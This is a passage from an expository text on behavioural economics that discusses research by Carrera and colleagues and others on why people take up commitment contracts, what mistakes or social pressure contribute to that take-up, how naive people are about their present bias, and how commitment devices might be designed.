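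The researchers then offered the opposite contract, which paid $80 only if the participant went *fewer* than 8, 12 or 16 times. Between 27% and 34% accepted, depending on the cut-off. About half of the people who took a contract to go more also took one to go less with the same cut-off. Someone who wanted to influence her later behaviour would have no reason to take both.

The participants do not seem to have misread the questions. Those who expected to go a lot thought they were more likely to succeed under the contract to go more and less likely under the contract to go less. Excluding people who failed attention or comprehension checks made almost no difference.

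Carrera and colleagues suggest that some people misjudge what a contract is worth to them, while others accept because they like to say yes or feel pressure to. Even random mistakes can make demand look much higher than it is. Suppose only 5% of people want a contract, but everyone makes the wrong choice 10% of the time. Then 14% will sign (0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.1), about two-thirds of them by mistake. Mistakes on this scale could account for much of the take-up among the smokers and the patients in Punjab who had no discount.

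Social pressure may have mattered too, since marketers or health workers made many of these offers in people's homes. In John's trial, 159 people signed up for the instalment account, but 45 of them never made the opening deposit, which staff tried to collect a week later. Some may have agreed only to be polite, though others may have lacked the money or changed their minds.

To measure self-knowledge without relying on contracts, Carrera and colleagues asked people how much they would pay to receive a reward for each visit. Someone who expects to go eight times should value an extra dollar per visit at about $8. If she would pay $10, the extra $2 is what she would pay to make herself go more often. By this measure, participants would pay an average of $1.78 to $3.00 for each extra visit, so they knew something about their bias. But the people who would pay most were hardly more likely to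 take the commitment contracts.

The researchers also told a random group how often they had been to the gym and that members tended to overestimate their future visits. The full version of this message lowered people's forecasts and raised the amount they would pay, beyond the rewards they expected to earn, to make themselves go more often. But it made them 8 percentage points less likely to take a contract to go more. If people signed because they knew their weaknesses, the message should have made them more likely to sign. The result fits the models of John and Laibson, in which people who know their bias well may avoid contracts with penalties they might have to pay.

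These results don't prove that people in earlier trials signed by mistake. The gym members risked money that the experimenters had promised them, whereas the smokers risked their own savings, and take-up is generally lower when people risk their own money. About half of the gym members who took a contract to go more refused the contract to go less. In a trial by Frank Schilbach, drinkers in India could choose payments that depended on staying sober. When this choice was free, 49% chose them, and 32% still did when it cost them money, which is harder to explain as politeness. But few trials included a check as direct as the contract to go less. Of the 33 studies of take-up that Carrera and colleagues counted, only eight discussed such explanations in depth.

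The same problem affects estimates of how naive people are. Bai and colleagues inferred their figures partly from the contracts people chose, assuming that nobody signed by mistake or under pressure. Carrera and colleagues used visits, forecasts and what people would pay for rewards. They estimated that participants had an average β of 0.55 but expected it to be 0.84. By these estimates, the participants were much less biased than the patients in Punjab, but they too greatly underestimated their bias.

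### Chosen and imposed commitment

Carrera and colleagues tested whether a commitment contract works better for people who want it, as it should if they choose it because they know it will help them. They gave some participants the 12-visit contract at random, in most cases regardless of what they had chosen. The contract raised attendance by 3.5 visits among people who had wanted it and by 4.0 among people who hadn't, so letting people choose did not direct it to those who would respond most.

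About 35% of the people who wanted a contract to go more would have missed the target and lost the $80. Carrera and colleagues estimate that signing left people worse off by an average of about $8 to $19, depending on the target. Part of this loss came from fines and part from the timing of visits, because a present-biased person tends to put off going at first and then has to go too often near the end to reach the target. The researchers estimate that paying everyone a fixed amount per visit would raise average attendance by the same amount at a lower cost to society, because each visit would earn the same reward whenever it took place. The best subsidy in their model is $7.54 per visit, which depends on assumptions about how much people benefit from exercise and how their costs of going vary from day to day.

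The designer of a commitment device could also let people choose whether to sign but set a minimum penalty. In the example with β = 0.7, an agent that would have chosen a penalty of 2.5 will work if the minimum is 5, and gain 10. If the minimum is 4, the agent will still fail, and will lose 4 instead of 2.5. In John's model too, a higher minimum helps partially naive people only if it makes them act or deters them from signing. The designer therefore needs to know how strong people's bias is, which the people themselves misjudge.

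People can also accept commitment by joining an organisation that imposes it. Laibson (2018), in *Private Paternalism, the Commitment Puzzle, and Model-Free Equilibrium*, argues that naive people may do this as well as sophisticated ones, if they choose organisations by how well earlier members have done. For example, a student might pick a course with weekly deadlines because most of its former students passed. She needs to find out how those students did, but she doesn't have to know that she would otherwise procrastinate.
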